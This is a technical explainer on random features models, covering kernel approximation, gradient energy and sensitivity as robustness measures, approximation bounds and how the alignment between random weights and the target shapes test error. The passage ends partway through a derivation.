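# Random features models and their robustness: how the fit between target, inputs and random weights shapes error and fragility

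## What is a random features model, and how is its robustness measured?

A random features model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer has random weights that never change. Training adjusts only the second layer's weights, which combine the first layer's outputs into a prediction. The model began in 2007 as a way to speed up large statistical computations. Theorists now often study it because, under suitable assumptions, they can calculate its error exactly, which they can rarely do for networks in which every layer learns.

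Theorists use the random features model to study fragility, among other things. Changes to an input that a person would hardly notice can make accurate neural networks predict badly. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. A common explanation is that the model's internal features are a poor fit for the task. They respond to directions that matter little for it, which makes the predictor unstable. The random features model is simple enough to test this explanation with formulas, provided that "fit" and "fragility" are carefully defined.

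### From kernels to random cosines

Kernel methods predict by similarity. Given n training inputs x_i with labels y_i, they compare a new input x with every training input through a fixed similarity function k, the kernel, and add up the results:

f(x) = Σ_i a_i k(x_i, x).

In kernel ridge regression, the usual kernel method for numerical labels, the coefficients are a = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is the n×n matrix of similarities between training inputs and λ ≥ 0 is a penalty that discourages overfitting. Solving for a takes time of order n³ and memory of order n², and Wang (2026), in *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions*, still gives these requirements as the reason to look for a method that needs less time and memory. With half a million training examples, K has 250 billion entries, which take up about two terabytes at double precision.

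Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), got rid of the matrix by approximating the kernel itself. They started from Bochner's theorem, a classical result about kernels that depend only on the difference x − x′. Such a kernel, if continuous, is a valid similarity function exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure. Scale the kernel so that k(x, x) = 1 and the measure becomes a probability distribution over frequency vectors w. The kernel is then an average of cosines:

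k(x, x′) = E_w[cos(w·(x − x′))].

An average over a distribution is something one can estimate by sampling. For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), the right distribution for w is itself a standard Gaussian. Draw m frequencies w_j from it, draw m phases b_j uniformly between 0 and 2π, and use

k(x, x′) ≈ (1/m) Σ_j √2 cos(w_j·x + b_j) · √2 cos(w_j·x′ + b_j).

This works because each term expands to cos(w_j·(x − x′)) + cos(w_j·(x + x′) + 2b_j). The second cosine averages to zero over the random phase b_j, and the first averages to the kernel.

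We can check the approximation by hand in one dimension. For two points at distance 1, the exact kernel value is e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607. Instead of random frequencies, we can use ten evenly spaced quantiles of the standard Gaussian: ±0.126, ±0.385, ±0.674, ±1.036 and ±1.645. Their cosines are 0.992, 0.927, 0.781, 0.509 and −0.074, which average 0.627. Averages from random draws scatter more. In *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, Sutherland and Schneider (2015) derived the exact variance for random phases and for a variant that uses a cosine and a sine of each frequency instead of a phase. Their formulas give the following standard errors for the Gaussian kernel.

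| Distance between the points | Exact kernel | Error, 100 features, random phases | Error, 10,000 features, random phases | Error, 10,000 features, cosine–sine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.072 | 0.0072 | 0.0022 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.084 | 0.0084 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.099 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |

The error shrinks like 1/√m, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many features. For a given pair of points, the error depends on the distance between them and not on the input dimension d. Cosine–sine pairs are never worse than random phases for this kernel, although all three software libraries that Sutherland and Schneider knew of used random phases.

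Once each input has become a list of m numbers, the remaining step is ordinary linear regression on those numbers, which takes time of order nm² and memory of order m². For half a million examples and 5,000 features, that is a ten-thousandfold saving in time. In Rahimi and Recht's 2007 experiments, 500 frequencies on a census dataset of 18,000 examples gave a relative error of 5% in 36 seconds, against 9% in 13 minutes for an exact kernel machine. But on a forest-cover dataset of 522,000 examples, 5,000 frequencies took 71 minutes and misclassified 11.6% of test points, while the exact method took 44 hours and misclassified 2.2%. A second kind of random feature, built from randomly placed grids, also reached 2.2%, in 25 minutes. Rahimi and Recht attributed the difference to how well each kind of feature suited the task, since smooth cosines suit interpolation and grids suit data in which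 only close neighbours are informative.

### The same model as a two-layer network

Replace the cosine by any fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function, and the predictor becomes

f(x) = Σ_j z_j σ(w_j·x), with j running from 1 to m.

This is a neural network with one hidden layer of m units. The first-layer weight vectors w_j are drawn at random from a chosen distribution and then stay fixed. Training changes only the output weights z_j. The same formula covers a phase b_j if every input has an extra coordinate equal to 1. In much of the theory, the w_j come from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Γ, which sets the directions in which the weight vectors tend to be long.

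Fitting is linear algebra. Let Φ be the n×m matrix whose entry in row i and column j is σ(w_j·x_i). Ridge regression picks the z that minimises ‖Φz − y‖² + λ‖z‖², and the solution is

z = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

The first form requires solving an m×m system and the second an n×n system, but they agree for every λ > 0. When the model is overparametrised, meaning it has more features than training samples, one can usually let λ shrink to zero. The second form then becomes Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y. These output weights interpolate the training data, which means they fit every label exactly, including the noise, and they have the smallest Euclidean norm of all weights that do so. Gradient descent started from z = 0 converges to the same weights, a standard fact that Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) use in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* to describe the trained model.

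Some analyses assume unlimited data. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) do this in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* so that noise and chance gaps in the sample cannot explain their results. Averages over the input distribution then replace the sums over training points, and the output weights become z = (U + λI)⁻¹v. Here U_jk = E[σ(w_j·x)σ(w_k·x)] measures how much features j and k overlap, and v_j = E[f⋆(x)σ(w_j·x)] measures how strongly feature j correlates with the target function f⋆, the true relation between input and output.

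The second form of the ridge solution also shows how the model relates to kernels. Put it into the predictor, and f(x) becomes a weighted sum of similarities between x and the training inputs, with Σ_j σ(w_j·x)σ(w_j·x′) as the similarity. Scale each feature by 1/√m and let m grow. By the law of large numbers the similarity settles on

k(x, x′) = E_w[σ(w·x)σ(w·x′)],

and the random features model turns into kernel ridge regression with this kernel. This is the kernel limit. The choice of activation and weight distribution fixes the kernel, so a bad choice of weights is still a bad choice with infinitely many features.

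Theorists study random features models, whose first layer is not trained, partly because they can vary the number of parameters, m, independently of the input dimension. Ordinary linear regression is easier still to analyse, but it has exactly one parameter per input dimension, so the effects of size and dimension can't be separated. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) gives this freedom as one attraction of random features models, and adds that the frozen first layer mimics the random initialisation of a real network. The model is nonlinear in its input but linear in the parameters it fits, and this linearity makes it solvable. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) obtained precise error formulas for such features and recovered double descent, a pattern known from large networks in which adding parameters makes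 test error rise towards the point where the model can just interpolate the training data, and then fall again.

Such formulas usually describe a limit in which d and m grow together at a fixed ratio ρ = m/d. A model can have ρ far above 1 and still have fewer features than training samples. Dohmatob and Bietti use "overparametrised" differently from this report, applying it when ρ > 1 even though their sample is infinite.

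### Error, slope and attack

Test error is the mean squared error on fresh, unperturbed inputs, E[(f(x) − f⋆(x))²]. Dividing it by the variance of the target gives the normalised test error. A predictor that always outputs the target's mean scores 1, and a perfect one scores 0.

Adversarial risk is what becomes of this error when someone may tamper with the inputs. Fix a distance r. For each test input x, an attacker picks the shift δ of length at most r that makes the error worst:

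adversarial risk = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of (f(x + δ) − f⋆(x))² ].

The true answer stays at its value for the original x, on the assumption that such a small change should not alter it. The maximum inside the average makes this quantity hard to compute, so most theory replaces it with something simpler.

The simplification comes from a first-order expansion. For small δ, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ, where the gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of slopes of f along each input coordinate. Among all shifts of length r, the one that points along the gradient (or directly against it) changes the output most, by r‖∇f(x)‖. An attacker who also knows the current error picks the sign that makes it worse. The error at x therefore grows from |f(x) − f⋆(x)| to about |f(x) − f⋆(x)| + r‖∇f(x)‖. Squaring and averaging gives, to first order,

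√(adversarial risk) ≤ √(test error) + r √(E‖∇f(x)‖²).

The last average, E‖∇f(x)‖², is the gradient energy. If a predictor has test error 0.01 and gradient energy 4, and the attacker has r = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.2, so the attack can raise the squared error from 0.01 to at most about 0.09. For a nearly perfect predictor, the first term is close to zero and adversarial risk is roughly r² times the gradient energy. Dohmatob and Bietti prove the underlying result, that the mean squared change in output under the worst small shift equals r² times the gradient energy plus terms that shrink faster than r² as r approaches zero. They call the gradient energy a measure of "robustness", although larger values mean a less robust predictor.

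The gradient energy of a random features model has an explicit formula, which is much of the reason for preferring this measure of robustness. The gradient is Σ_j z_j σ′(w_j·x) w_j, so the gradient energy is zᵀCz, where C_jk = (w_j·w_k) E[σ′(w_j·x)σ′(w_k·x)]. Large output weights z_j, long first-layer weight vectors w_j, and overlapping features whose contributions add rather than cancel all increase it.

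Low gradient energy does not by itself make a predictor good. A constant predictor has zero gradient energy and an attacker cannot change its output, but its adversarial risk is still as high as its ordinary error. Halving every output weight divides the gradient energy by four without making the predictor steadier relative to the size of its signal. The relative gradient energy corrects for this by dividing the gradient energy by the variance of the predictor's output, so scaling down the output leaves it unchanged. This correction matters because a poorly fitting model often shrinks its output.

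Bombari and colleagues instead measure sensitivity, which they define at a test point x as ‖x‖·‖∇f(x)‖. Their attacker may move an input by a fixed fraction of its length. For an image with d pixels, this amounts to changing every pixel by a fixed amount, so the length of the change grows like √d. By the same expansion, the output then moves by at most that fraction times the sensitivity. If labels stay about the same size as the problem grows, a robust model has to keep its sensitivity bounded. The same predictor can therefore be robust by one measure and fragile by the other, because gradient energy and sensitivity assume perturbations whose sizes scale differently.

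A small Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of f anywhere, guarantees robustness, but a large one is weak evidence of fragility because the steepest spot may lie where inputs almost never fall. Dohmatob and Bietti illustrate this with the quadratic f(x) = ½xᵀBx + c and standard Gaussian inputs. Its gradient is Bx and its gradient energy is ‖B‖², where ‖B‖ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Typical inputs have length about √d, so we can restrict the search to that distance from the origin, where the steepest slope is √d times the largest eigenvalue of B in absolute value. If B has a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 1, and d = 10,000, the typical slope is about 1 and the steepest is 100. Among inputs of typical length, only those that point almost exactly along the corresponding eigenvector have a slope near 100. Bombari and colleagues make the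 same point about attackers, who choose the perturbation but not the test input, whereas the Lipschitz constant is the worst case over both.

Averaging slopes can also hide fragility. A function can be flat at nearly every input and still contain many tiny regions where its value jumps. Few inputs fall inside these regions, but many may be close to one. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) describe this problem for classifiers in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*. Because a classifier outputs labels, slopes are not useful, so they measure the share of inputs that lie within distance r of a point with a different predicted label. For smooth predictors, gradient energy serves the same purpose when r is small, but the first-order expansion needs to be checked when r is larger.

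### Hermite degrees

For Gaussian inputs, we can use Hermite polynomials to see where gradient energy comes from. If t is a standard Gaussian variable, the non-constant ones are t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t, and so on. They all have mean zero and are uncorrelated with each other. The subtractions are needed because the raw powers overlap. For example, t² has mean 1, so part of it is a constant, which subtracting 1 removes.

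Any function of a Gaussian input with finite variance splits into a sum of such pieces. With several input coordinates the pieces are products, and the degree of a product is the sum of the degrees of its factors, so x₁x₂ has degree 2, like x₁² − 1. The Hermite degree thus counts the order of nonlinearity, which is how *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) describes it. Because the pieces are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the whole function. Write V_k for the part of the variance at degree k. Then

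E‖∇f(x)‖² = Σ_k k·V_k.

Lange and colleagues state this identity for polynomials, and it extends to any function whose gradient energy is finite. It follows from the derivatives of the Hermite polynomials. If each one-dimensional polynomial H_k (k ≥ 1) is scaled to have variance 1, its derivative is √k·H_{k−1}. Differentiating therefore multiplies the coefficient at degree k by √k, and squaring makes that factor k. With several coordinates, the contributions of all the partial derivatives add up to a factor equal to the total degree.

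Two examples show the identity at work.

For f(x) = x₁, all the variance is at degree 1 and equals 1, so the identity gives a gradient energy of 1 × 1 = 1. Calculating the gradient directly gives the same result. It is 1 in the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere, so its squared length is 1 at every input.

For f(x) = x₁² − 1, all the variance is at degree 2. The variance is E[x₁⁴] − 1 = 3 − 1 = 2, so the identity gives a mean squared gradient norm of 2 × 2 = 4. A direct calculation agrees, since the gradient's only nonzero coordinate is the first, 2x₁, and the mean of 4x₁² is 4.

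The relative gradient energies are 1 and 2. In general, the relative gradient energy is the average degree of the function, with each degree weighted by its share of the variance. For standard Gaussian inputs it is at least 1, and only linear functions have a value of exactly 1. A purely quadratic function has the value 2 whatever its matrix. Functions that oscillate quickly have much larger values. A cosine feature from the Gaussian kernel above has a frequency vector with squared length near d, and with a random phase its relative gradient energy is also about d. In 1,000 dimensions, a single such feature is extremely sensitive to small changes in the input, so any stability in the fitted predictor must come from how the features combine.

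Standard Gaussian inputs have squared length close to d, so for ordinary smooth predictors the mean squared sensitivity is roughly d times the gradient energy. The floor on gradient energy makes this at least about d times the variance of the output. Even the simple function f(x) = x₁ has sensitivity near √d. When inputs spread equally in all directions, a predictor can therefore have bounded sensitivity on average only if its output hardly varies from one input to the next. Bounded sensitivity is easier to achieve when inputs have a few dominant directions, because a function can follow those directions with a gentle slope and still vary a lot.

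### Four things that can fail to match

In this literature, "misalignment" refers to several different situations. Suppose the task is to predict the price of a house from d measurements, and the price depends only on floor area.

The random first-layer weights fit the target poorly if they are small along the floor-area direction and large along others, because the features then respond mostly to inputs that do not affect the price. Dohmatob and Bietti analyse this case, and for quadratic targets they measure the fit with a single alignment coefficient, α.

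The target and the inputs mismatch if the target depends on floor area but nearly all the houses have the same floor area. The data then carry little signal about that dependence, whatever the weights are. Dohmatob and Bietti also mention this kind of mismatch when they introduce their results, but it cannot arise in their random features theorems, which use standard Gaussian inputs that have no preferred direction.

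The inputs and the weights are mismatched if, for example, the houses differ mainly in location but the weights have large components only along measurements that barely vary. Each feature depends on x only through w_j·x. If that product hardly changes from house to house, the feature is nearly constant, and the output weights have to be large for its small variation to affect the output.

Finally, the training and test inputs may differ in distribution while the rule relating inputs to outputs stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. For example, a model may be trained on small flats and then used to price large villas, where the same rule relates floor area to price. Covariate shift can change the measured robustness of the same predictor because gradient energy is an average over inputs. The function x₁² − 1 has gradient energy 4 when x₁ has standard deviation 1, and 36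 when the test inputs have standard deviation 3.

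## Which functions can random features represent, given where the weights are drawn from?

A random features model can only output weighted sums of its m randomly drawn features. With enough features of a suitable kind, these sums can approximate almost any function, but the number needed depends on the target and on the distribution of the random weights.

### The price of a mismatch between weights and target

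Rahimi and Recht gave a general upper bound in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008). Suppose the target is a continuous mixture of features,

f⋆(x) = ∫ a(w) φ(x; w) dw,

where φ(x; w) is the feature with weight vector w, for example a cosine, and never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The function a(w) gives the amount of each feature that the target contains. Let p(w) be the density of the weight distribution, and suppose some number C satisfies

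|a(w)| ≤ C·p(w) for every w.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw, some choice of output weights has a root mean squared error of at most

(C/√m) · (1 + √(2 log(1/δ))).

This holds for any input distribution, and the dimension d enters only through C.

The proof is a Monte Carlo argument. Multiplying and dividing by p turns the target into an average over the weight distribution, f⋆(x) = E_w[h(w)φ(x; w)], with h(w) = a(w)/p(w). If we draw w₁, …, w_m from p and set each output weight to z_j = h(w_j)/m, the predictor is a sample average whose expectation at every x is f⋆(x). Each term is at most C in absolute value, so the average has variance at most C²/m and standard deviation at most C/√m. Replacing one of the m weight vectors changes the predictor by at most 2C/m, so the error is rarely far from its mean, which accounts for the factor containing δ. We can't compute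 these output weights in practice because a(w) is unknown, but they exist, and least squares with unlimited data does at least as well.

C measures the mismatch between the target and the random weights. If the target relies on weight vectors that p seldom produces, the few that are drawn need large output weights, and the average needs more features to converge. C is smallest when p is proportional to |a|. A mismatch also increases the amount of training data needed. For classification with n training samples, Rahimi and Recht bound the excess error by a multiple of C(1/√n + 1/√m).

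A Gaussian example shows how quickly the price can rise. Take cosine features and the target f⋆(x) = exp(−s²‖x‖²/2), a smooth bump around the origin. By the Fourier formula behind the Gaussian kernel, a(w) is the density of N(0, s²I). If we draw the weights from N(0, I) instead, the ratio is

h(w) = s^(−d) · exp(−(‖w‖²/2)(1/s² − 1)).

For s below 1, the ratio peaks at w = 0, so C = s^(−d). With s = 0.9 and d = 100, C is about 38,000, and reducing C/√m to 0.1 requires about 140 billion features. For s above 1, the ratio grows without limit, so C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

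But this upper bound is very loose here. The ratio is enormous only near w = 0, and draws from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions are almost never that short, since their typical length is 10. The variance of the Monte Carlo average depends on the mean square of the ratio rather than on its maximum. In this example the mean square is (s√(2 − s²))^(−d), which is finite for every s below √2. The following values are for d = 100.

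| Scale s that the target needs | Largest ratio, C | Root mean square ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 9.5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.8 | 4.9 × 10⁹ | 32 |
| 0.9 | 38,000 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | infinite | 3.1 |
| 1.2 | infinite | 217 |
| 1.5 | infinite | infinite |

At s = 0.9, about 630 features are enough for a root mean squared error of 0.1. The model also works well at s = 1.1, although C is infinite. Rudi and Rosasco (2016) describe the general case in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*. The targets whose ratio has a finite mean square make up the function space of the kernel that the features approximate, and this space contains every target with a finite C.

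The table also shows that a mismatch compounds over directions. C is 38,000 when the scale is off by ten per cent in all 100 directions, but only 1.7 when it is off by that much in five of them.

Rahimi and Recht note that when features are close to linearly dependent, one can often rewrite the same target with a smaller C. In the extreme case of purely linear features, any d linearly independent weight vectors can be combined to produce every linear function, whatever distribution they were drawn from.

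Rahimi and Recht's 2008 experiments also had a mild mismatch between the weight distribution and the target. Their features were decision stumps, each of which checks whether one randomly chosen coordinate exceeds a random threshold. In an activity-recognition dataset, about 200 of the 223 coordinates were irrelevant, so roughly nine in ten stumps tested an irrelevant coordinate. For a target that spread its weight evenly over the other 23 coordinates, this would raise C about tenfold. The random method needed more stumps than Adaboost, which selects its stumps one by one, but it came close to Adaboost's accuracy in a tenth to a thousandth of the time. The same weight distribution worked for all three datasets tested, after Rahimi and Recht centred each coordinate and scaled it to unit variance.

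### When too few features must fail

To prove that random features fail, one has to show that no choice of output weights gives a small error. The simplest case is linear, with m features w_j·x, a target w⋆·x with ‖w⋆‖ = 1, and standard Gaussian inputs x in d dimensions. The w_j are drawn from a distribution with no preferred direction. The predictor can only use directions in the span of the w_j, a random m-dimensional subspace that captures on average a fraction m/d of the squared length of w⋆. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved that if m ≤ d/2, the squared error is at least 1/4, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in d.

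The same counting applies to nonlinear targets, but with more dimensions to cover. There are about d^ℓ/ℓ! monomials of degree ℓ in d variables. For d = 100, there are 5,050 quadratic and 171,700 cubic monomials. Random features with no preferred direction are spread evenly over all of these, and a target of degree ℓ may be any combination of the monomials of that degree.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, turned this count into a theorem. They assume inputs uniform on a sphere of radius √d, weights uniform on the unit sphere, and unlimited data. If m lies between d^(ℓ+ε) and d^(ℓ+1−ε) for some small ε > 0, then as d grows the model fits only the part of the target up to degree ℓ. The activation must have nonzero Hermite components at every degree up to ℓ. The plain ReLU, max(0, t), lacks the odd degrees from 3 upwards, but a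 shifted ReLU has them. The error plotted against log m/log d is a staircase that drops near each whole number.

For example, suppose the target is a single ReLU neuron, max(0, w⋆·x) with ‖w⋆‖ = 1. In high dimension, 73% of its variance is at Hermite degree 1, 23% at degree 2 and about 3% at higher degrees. The normalised test error therefore settles at 27% with between d and d² features, and at about 3% with between d² and d³. At d = 100, these ranges are roughly 100 to 10,000 and 10,000 to a million features, though the theorem describes a limit and the transition between ranges is gradual at finite d. A network with one neuron represents the target exactly, and gradient descent finds it if the first layer is trained.

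In simulations with up to 100 dimensions, Ghorbani and colleagues also tried a quadratic target, the sum of squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of squares of the other half. The random features model predicted this target no better than a constant would.

These failures occur because the weights have no preferred direction, not because they are random. For the cubic target Σ(x_i³ − 3x_i), in d = 30 and d = 50 dimensions, Ghorbani and colleagues drew weight vectors that each pointed along a single coordinate axis, with random lengths, and fitted only the output weights. The error fell well below that of a constant predictor. With uniformly random directions, this target would need on the order of d³ features, which is 27,000 for d = 30 and 125,000 for d = 50. Knowing the relevant directions helps in the same way. If a quadratic target depends on five known directions out of 100,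 weights confined to those five have to cover 15 monomials instead of 5,050.

Yehudai and Shamir proved an exponential lower bound for a single neuron. Their inputs are standard Gaussian and their target is max(0, w⋆·x + b⋆), where w⋆ has length d³ and the offset b⋆ may be as large as 6d⁴ + 1. For a suitable offset and large enough d, random features reach a squared error of 1/50 only if

m · max_j |z_j| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴),

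where c > 0 is a universal constant. The theorem covers networks of any depth whose first operation is a random linear map and whose outputs are not themselves exponentially large. The proof adds up about 6d² ReLU neurons, all with the same direction but different offsets, into a function that oscillates like a sine wave. A fast oscillation in a random direction is almost uncorrelated with any function chosen beforehand, so sums of features with moderate output weights miss it. If the features could approximate each of the neurons well, they could also approximate the sum. So at least one neuron must be out of reach.

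This bound constrains the product of m and the largest output weight, so it does not exclude a small number of features with huge output weights. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that this restriction could be removed. The bound also concerns an extremely high accuracy. With ‖w⋆‖ = d³, the neuron's input has a standard deviation of d³, so if the kink is near the middle of the inputs, a squared error of 1/50 is a normalised test error of about 0.06/d⁶, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ at d = 100. Degree counting is more informative about ordinary accuracies, because it gives the error at each number of features.

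Yehudai and Shamir also prove that networks wide enough to behave like random features can learn polynomials of any fixed degree, with a width that grows polynomially in d. But for quadratics in 100 dimensions with ordinary activation functions, the width in their theorem has more than 140 digits. For realistic sizes, the degree count is the better guide here too.

With finite data, the number of samples n also limits what the model can learn. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, showed that the smaller of m and n determines how much of the target the model learns. More data does not help when m is much smaller than n, and more features do not help when m is much larger, because the model already performs like its kernel limit. Their theorem requires m and n to differ by a factor that grows with the size of the problem. Hu,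 Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, computed the exact limiting error for inputs uniform on a sphere when m and n grow as any powers of d, including equal ones. They found the peak of double descent at m = n.

### Smoothness, capacity and the number of features

Degree counting relies on symmetry. For general inputs and weights, the kernel's eigenfunctions e₁, e₂, … replace the polynomials. They are uncorrelated over the input distribution and have mean square 1. The kernel k(x, x′) equals Σ_i μ_i e_i(x)e_i(x′), where the eigenvalues μ_i fall towards zero. When μ_i is large, typical random features contain a lot of e_i, so the model learns e_i easily. Two conditions then describe how hard a problem is.

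The source condition constrains the target f⋆ = Σ_i c_i e_i. It holds with exponent β if c_i = μ_i^β g_i for some g_i with Σ_i g_i² < ∞. A large β means that the target consists mostly of eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, and such a target is called smooth relative to the kernel. If β is at least 1/2, the target belongs to the kernel's function space. If β is below 1/2, the target may lie outside that space, but functions in the space can still approximate it.

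The capacity condition depends on the kernel and the inputs, not on the target. It holds with exponent γ, between 0 and 1, if the kernel's i-th largest eigenvalue falls at least as fast as i^(−1/γ). When γ is small, only a few eigenfunctions matter at any given accuracy, and the model has little capacity to fit noise.

Rudi and Rosasco turned the two exponents into a number of features. For β between 1/2 and 1, they set the ridge penalty (per training sample) to λ = n^(−1/(2β+γ)). The error in excess of the best possible then falls at least as fast as n^(−2β/(2β+γ)), which is the rate of exact kernel ridge regression. Up to a logarithm, this takes

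m ≈ n^((1 + γ(2β − 1))/(2β + γ)) features.

In the worst case Rudi and Rosasco allow, β = 1/2 and γ = 1, about √n·log n features give an error of order 1/√n. Rahimi and Recht's 2008 bound required a number of features proportional to n for the same error. With a million samples, the new count is in the thousands, apart from a constant. Rudi and Rosasco proved that these numbers of features suffice, but not that they are necessary.

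Rudi and Rosasco's √n features are compatible with the finding of Mei and colleagues that the model needs more features than samples to match its kernel limit, because the two theorems describe different limits. Rudi and Rosasco fix the problem and let the number of samples n grow, whereas Mei and colleagues let the input dimension d grow too. For a target of degree ℓ and weights without a preferred direction, the eigenvalues at that degree are of order d^(−ℓ), so the target's squared norm in the kernel's function space is of order d^ℓ. Rudi and Rosasco's error bound is roughly this squared norm divided by √n, so it becomes small only when n exceeds d^(2ℓ). By then √n exceeds d^ℓ, the number of features given by degree counting.

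### Drawing the weights where the data need them

The features are not all equally useful. Let b_i(w) be the coefficient of the feature φ(·; w) on the eigenfunction e_i. The feature's leverage score is

Σ_i b_i(w)²/(μ_i + λ).

The score is high for a feature that contains much of an eigenfunction that most other features lack, so leaving it out does more damage than leaving out a typical feature. The average score over the weight distribution is Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + λ), which is roughly the number of eigenvalues above λ and is at most of order λ^(−γ). The largest score may be as high as order 1/λ. Under plain sampling, the largest score determines how many features are needed, because m must be large enough for the rare but important features to be drawn.

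Leverage-score sampling removes the gap between the largest score and the average. It draws w with probability proportional to p(w) times its score, then divides each feature by the square root of its score (up to a constant). This gives all features the same leverage without changing the kernel. At β = 1/2, Rudi and Rosasco's feature count falls from n^(1/(1+γ)) to n^(γ/(1+γ)). With γ = 1/2 and a million samples, that is about 100 features instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

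This method fixes only part of a mismatch because it leaves the kernel unchanged. The scores depend on the inputs and the features but not on the labels. A target that is rough relative to the kernel stays rough, and β stays the same. Changing β requires changing the kernel, for example by drawing the weights from a different distribution without rescaling the features to compensate.

The exact scores are also hard to obtain in practice because they depend on the unknown input distribution. The obvious way to estimate them from the sample requires inverting the n×n kernel matrix that random features are meant to avoid. Rudi and Rosasco called their construction theoretical for this reason and suggested using approximate scores instead.

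### Targets outside the kernel's function space

Rudi and Rosasco's theorems cover only β ≥ 1/2. Later work covered smaller β but still required 2β + γ ≥ 1, which excludes the roughest targets. In October 2026, Wang weakened the requirement to 2β + γ > η, where η is the embedding index, a number between γ and 1 that is small when functions in the kernel's space cannot have tall, narrow peaks. For well-behaved kernels, η equals γ and the theorem covers every β above 0 and up to 1. The error still falls at the rate n^(−2β/(2β+γ)). Wang cites a matching lower bound, so no other method can have a faster rate over the whole class of such targets.

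The sampling scheme affects how many features are needed. The table gives Wang's exponents for that number at γ = 1/4, omitting logarithmic factors. Sampling is "compatible" if it brings the largest leverage score down to the order of the average, as leverage-score sampling does.

| Smoothness β | Excess error | Features, plain sampling | Features, compatible sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | n^−0.44 | n^2.22 | n^0.56 |
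| 0.2 | n^−0.62 | n^1.54 | n^0.38 |
| 0.4 | n^−0.76 | n^0.95 | n^0.24 |
| 0.5 | n^−0.80 | n^0.80 | n^0.20 |
| 0.75 | n^−0.86 | n^0.64 | n^0.43 |
| 1 | n^−0.89 | n^0.56 | n^0.56 |

For the two roughest targets, plain sampling needs more features than there are samples, and the exact kernel method would take less computation. Compatible sampling needs far fewer features than samples for every target. Its advantage shrinks as the target gets smoother and disappears at β = 1.

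Wang's simulations show why compatible sampling can require fewer features than plain sampling. The inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with n = 2,048. Plain sampling draws individual sine or cosine waves with probability proportional to their eigenvalues. A wave with ten periods comes up about once in 8,200 draws, so a model with 1,024 features will usually lack it. The compatible features are copies of a single peaked function centred at random positions, and each copy contains every frequency. Both constructions approximate the same kernel. With about 32 peaked features, the error was already close to that of the exact kernel method, while reaching a similar error with waves took far more features for β = 0.1 and 0.2. For β = 0.75, the two kinds performed almost alike.

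In the title of Wang's paper, "robust learning" means robustness to heavy-tailed noise (training labels with occasional extreme errors), not to attacks on the inputs. As long as the noise has a finite third absolute moment, the error rate and the number of features are the same as for Gaussian noise, and only the minimum sample size increases. For the simulations with compatible features and β = 0.1, the theory predicts that the error falls as n^−0.44. Wang measured exponents of −0.44 with Gaussian noise and of −0.47 and −0.48 with two kinds of heavy-tailed noise.

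## How does alignment change the test error?

For a quadratic target, a single number measures how well the random weights fit the target and determines the lowest test error the model can reach at moderate widths. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) derived this error exactly in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*. Results for finite data and for inputs with preferred directions are more complicated but follow the same pattern.

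### A quadratic target

Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the data are unlimited, and the target is

f⋆(x) = xᵀBx − tr B,

where B is a symmetric d×d matrix. The eigenvectors of B are the directions on which the target depends, and the eigenvalues give the strength of the dependence. Subtracting the trace makes the mean zero. The weight vectors w_j come from N(0, Γ), with tr Γ = 1 so that their mean squared length is 1. The alignment between the target and the weights is

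α = tr(BΓ)/(‖B‖‖Γ‖),

with Frobenius norms. This is the cosine of the angle between B and Γ if we treat each matrix as a list of d² numbers. It equals 1 only when Γ is a positive multiple of B. If B has no negative eigenvalues, α is 0 only when the weights have no component along any direction that the target uses. The notation comes from Dohmatob and Bietti, who found that α governs the model's gradient energy as well as its error.

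The error is easiest to derive for the activation σ(t) = t² − 1. Feature j is then xᵀ(w_jw_jᵀ)x − 1, so the predictor is a quadratic function with matrix Σ_j z_j w_jw_jᵀ. For standard Gaussian inputs, the mean squared difference between two centred quadratic functions with matrices A and B is 2‖A − B‖². Least squares therefore projects the target's matrix B onto the span of the matrices w_jw_jᵀ. The share of the target's variance that the model explains is the squared length of this projection divided by ‖B‖².

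When d is large and m is proportional to d, this projection is simple. Each matrix w_jw_jᵀ has squared norm close to 1, and two different ones have an average inner product of ‖Γ‖². The inner product of w_jw_jᵀ with B is w_jᵀBw_j, which is close to its mean, tr(BΓ). To a good approximation the features are therefore interchangeable, and the best output weights are all equal. The predictor's matrix is then a multiple of the average

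M = (1/m) Σ_j w_jw_jᵀ,

whose inner product with B is tr(BΓ) and whose squared norm is about ‖Γ‖² + 1/m. The explained share is the squared cosine of the angle between M and B:

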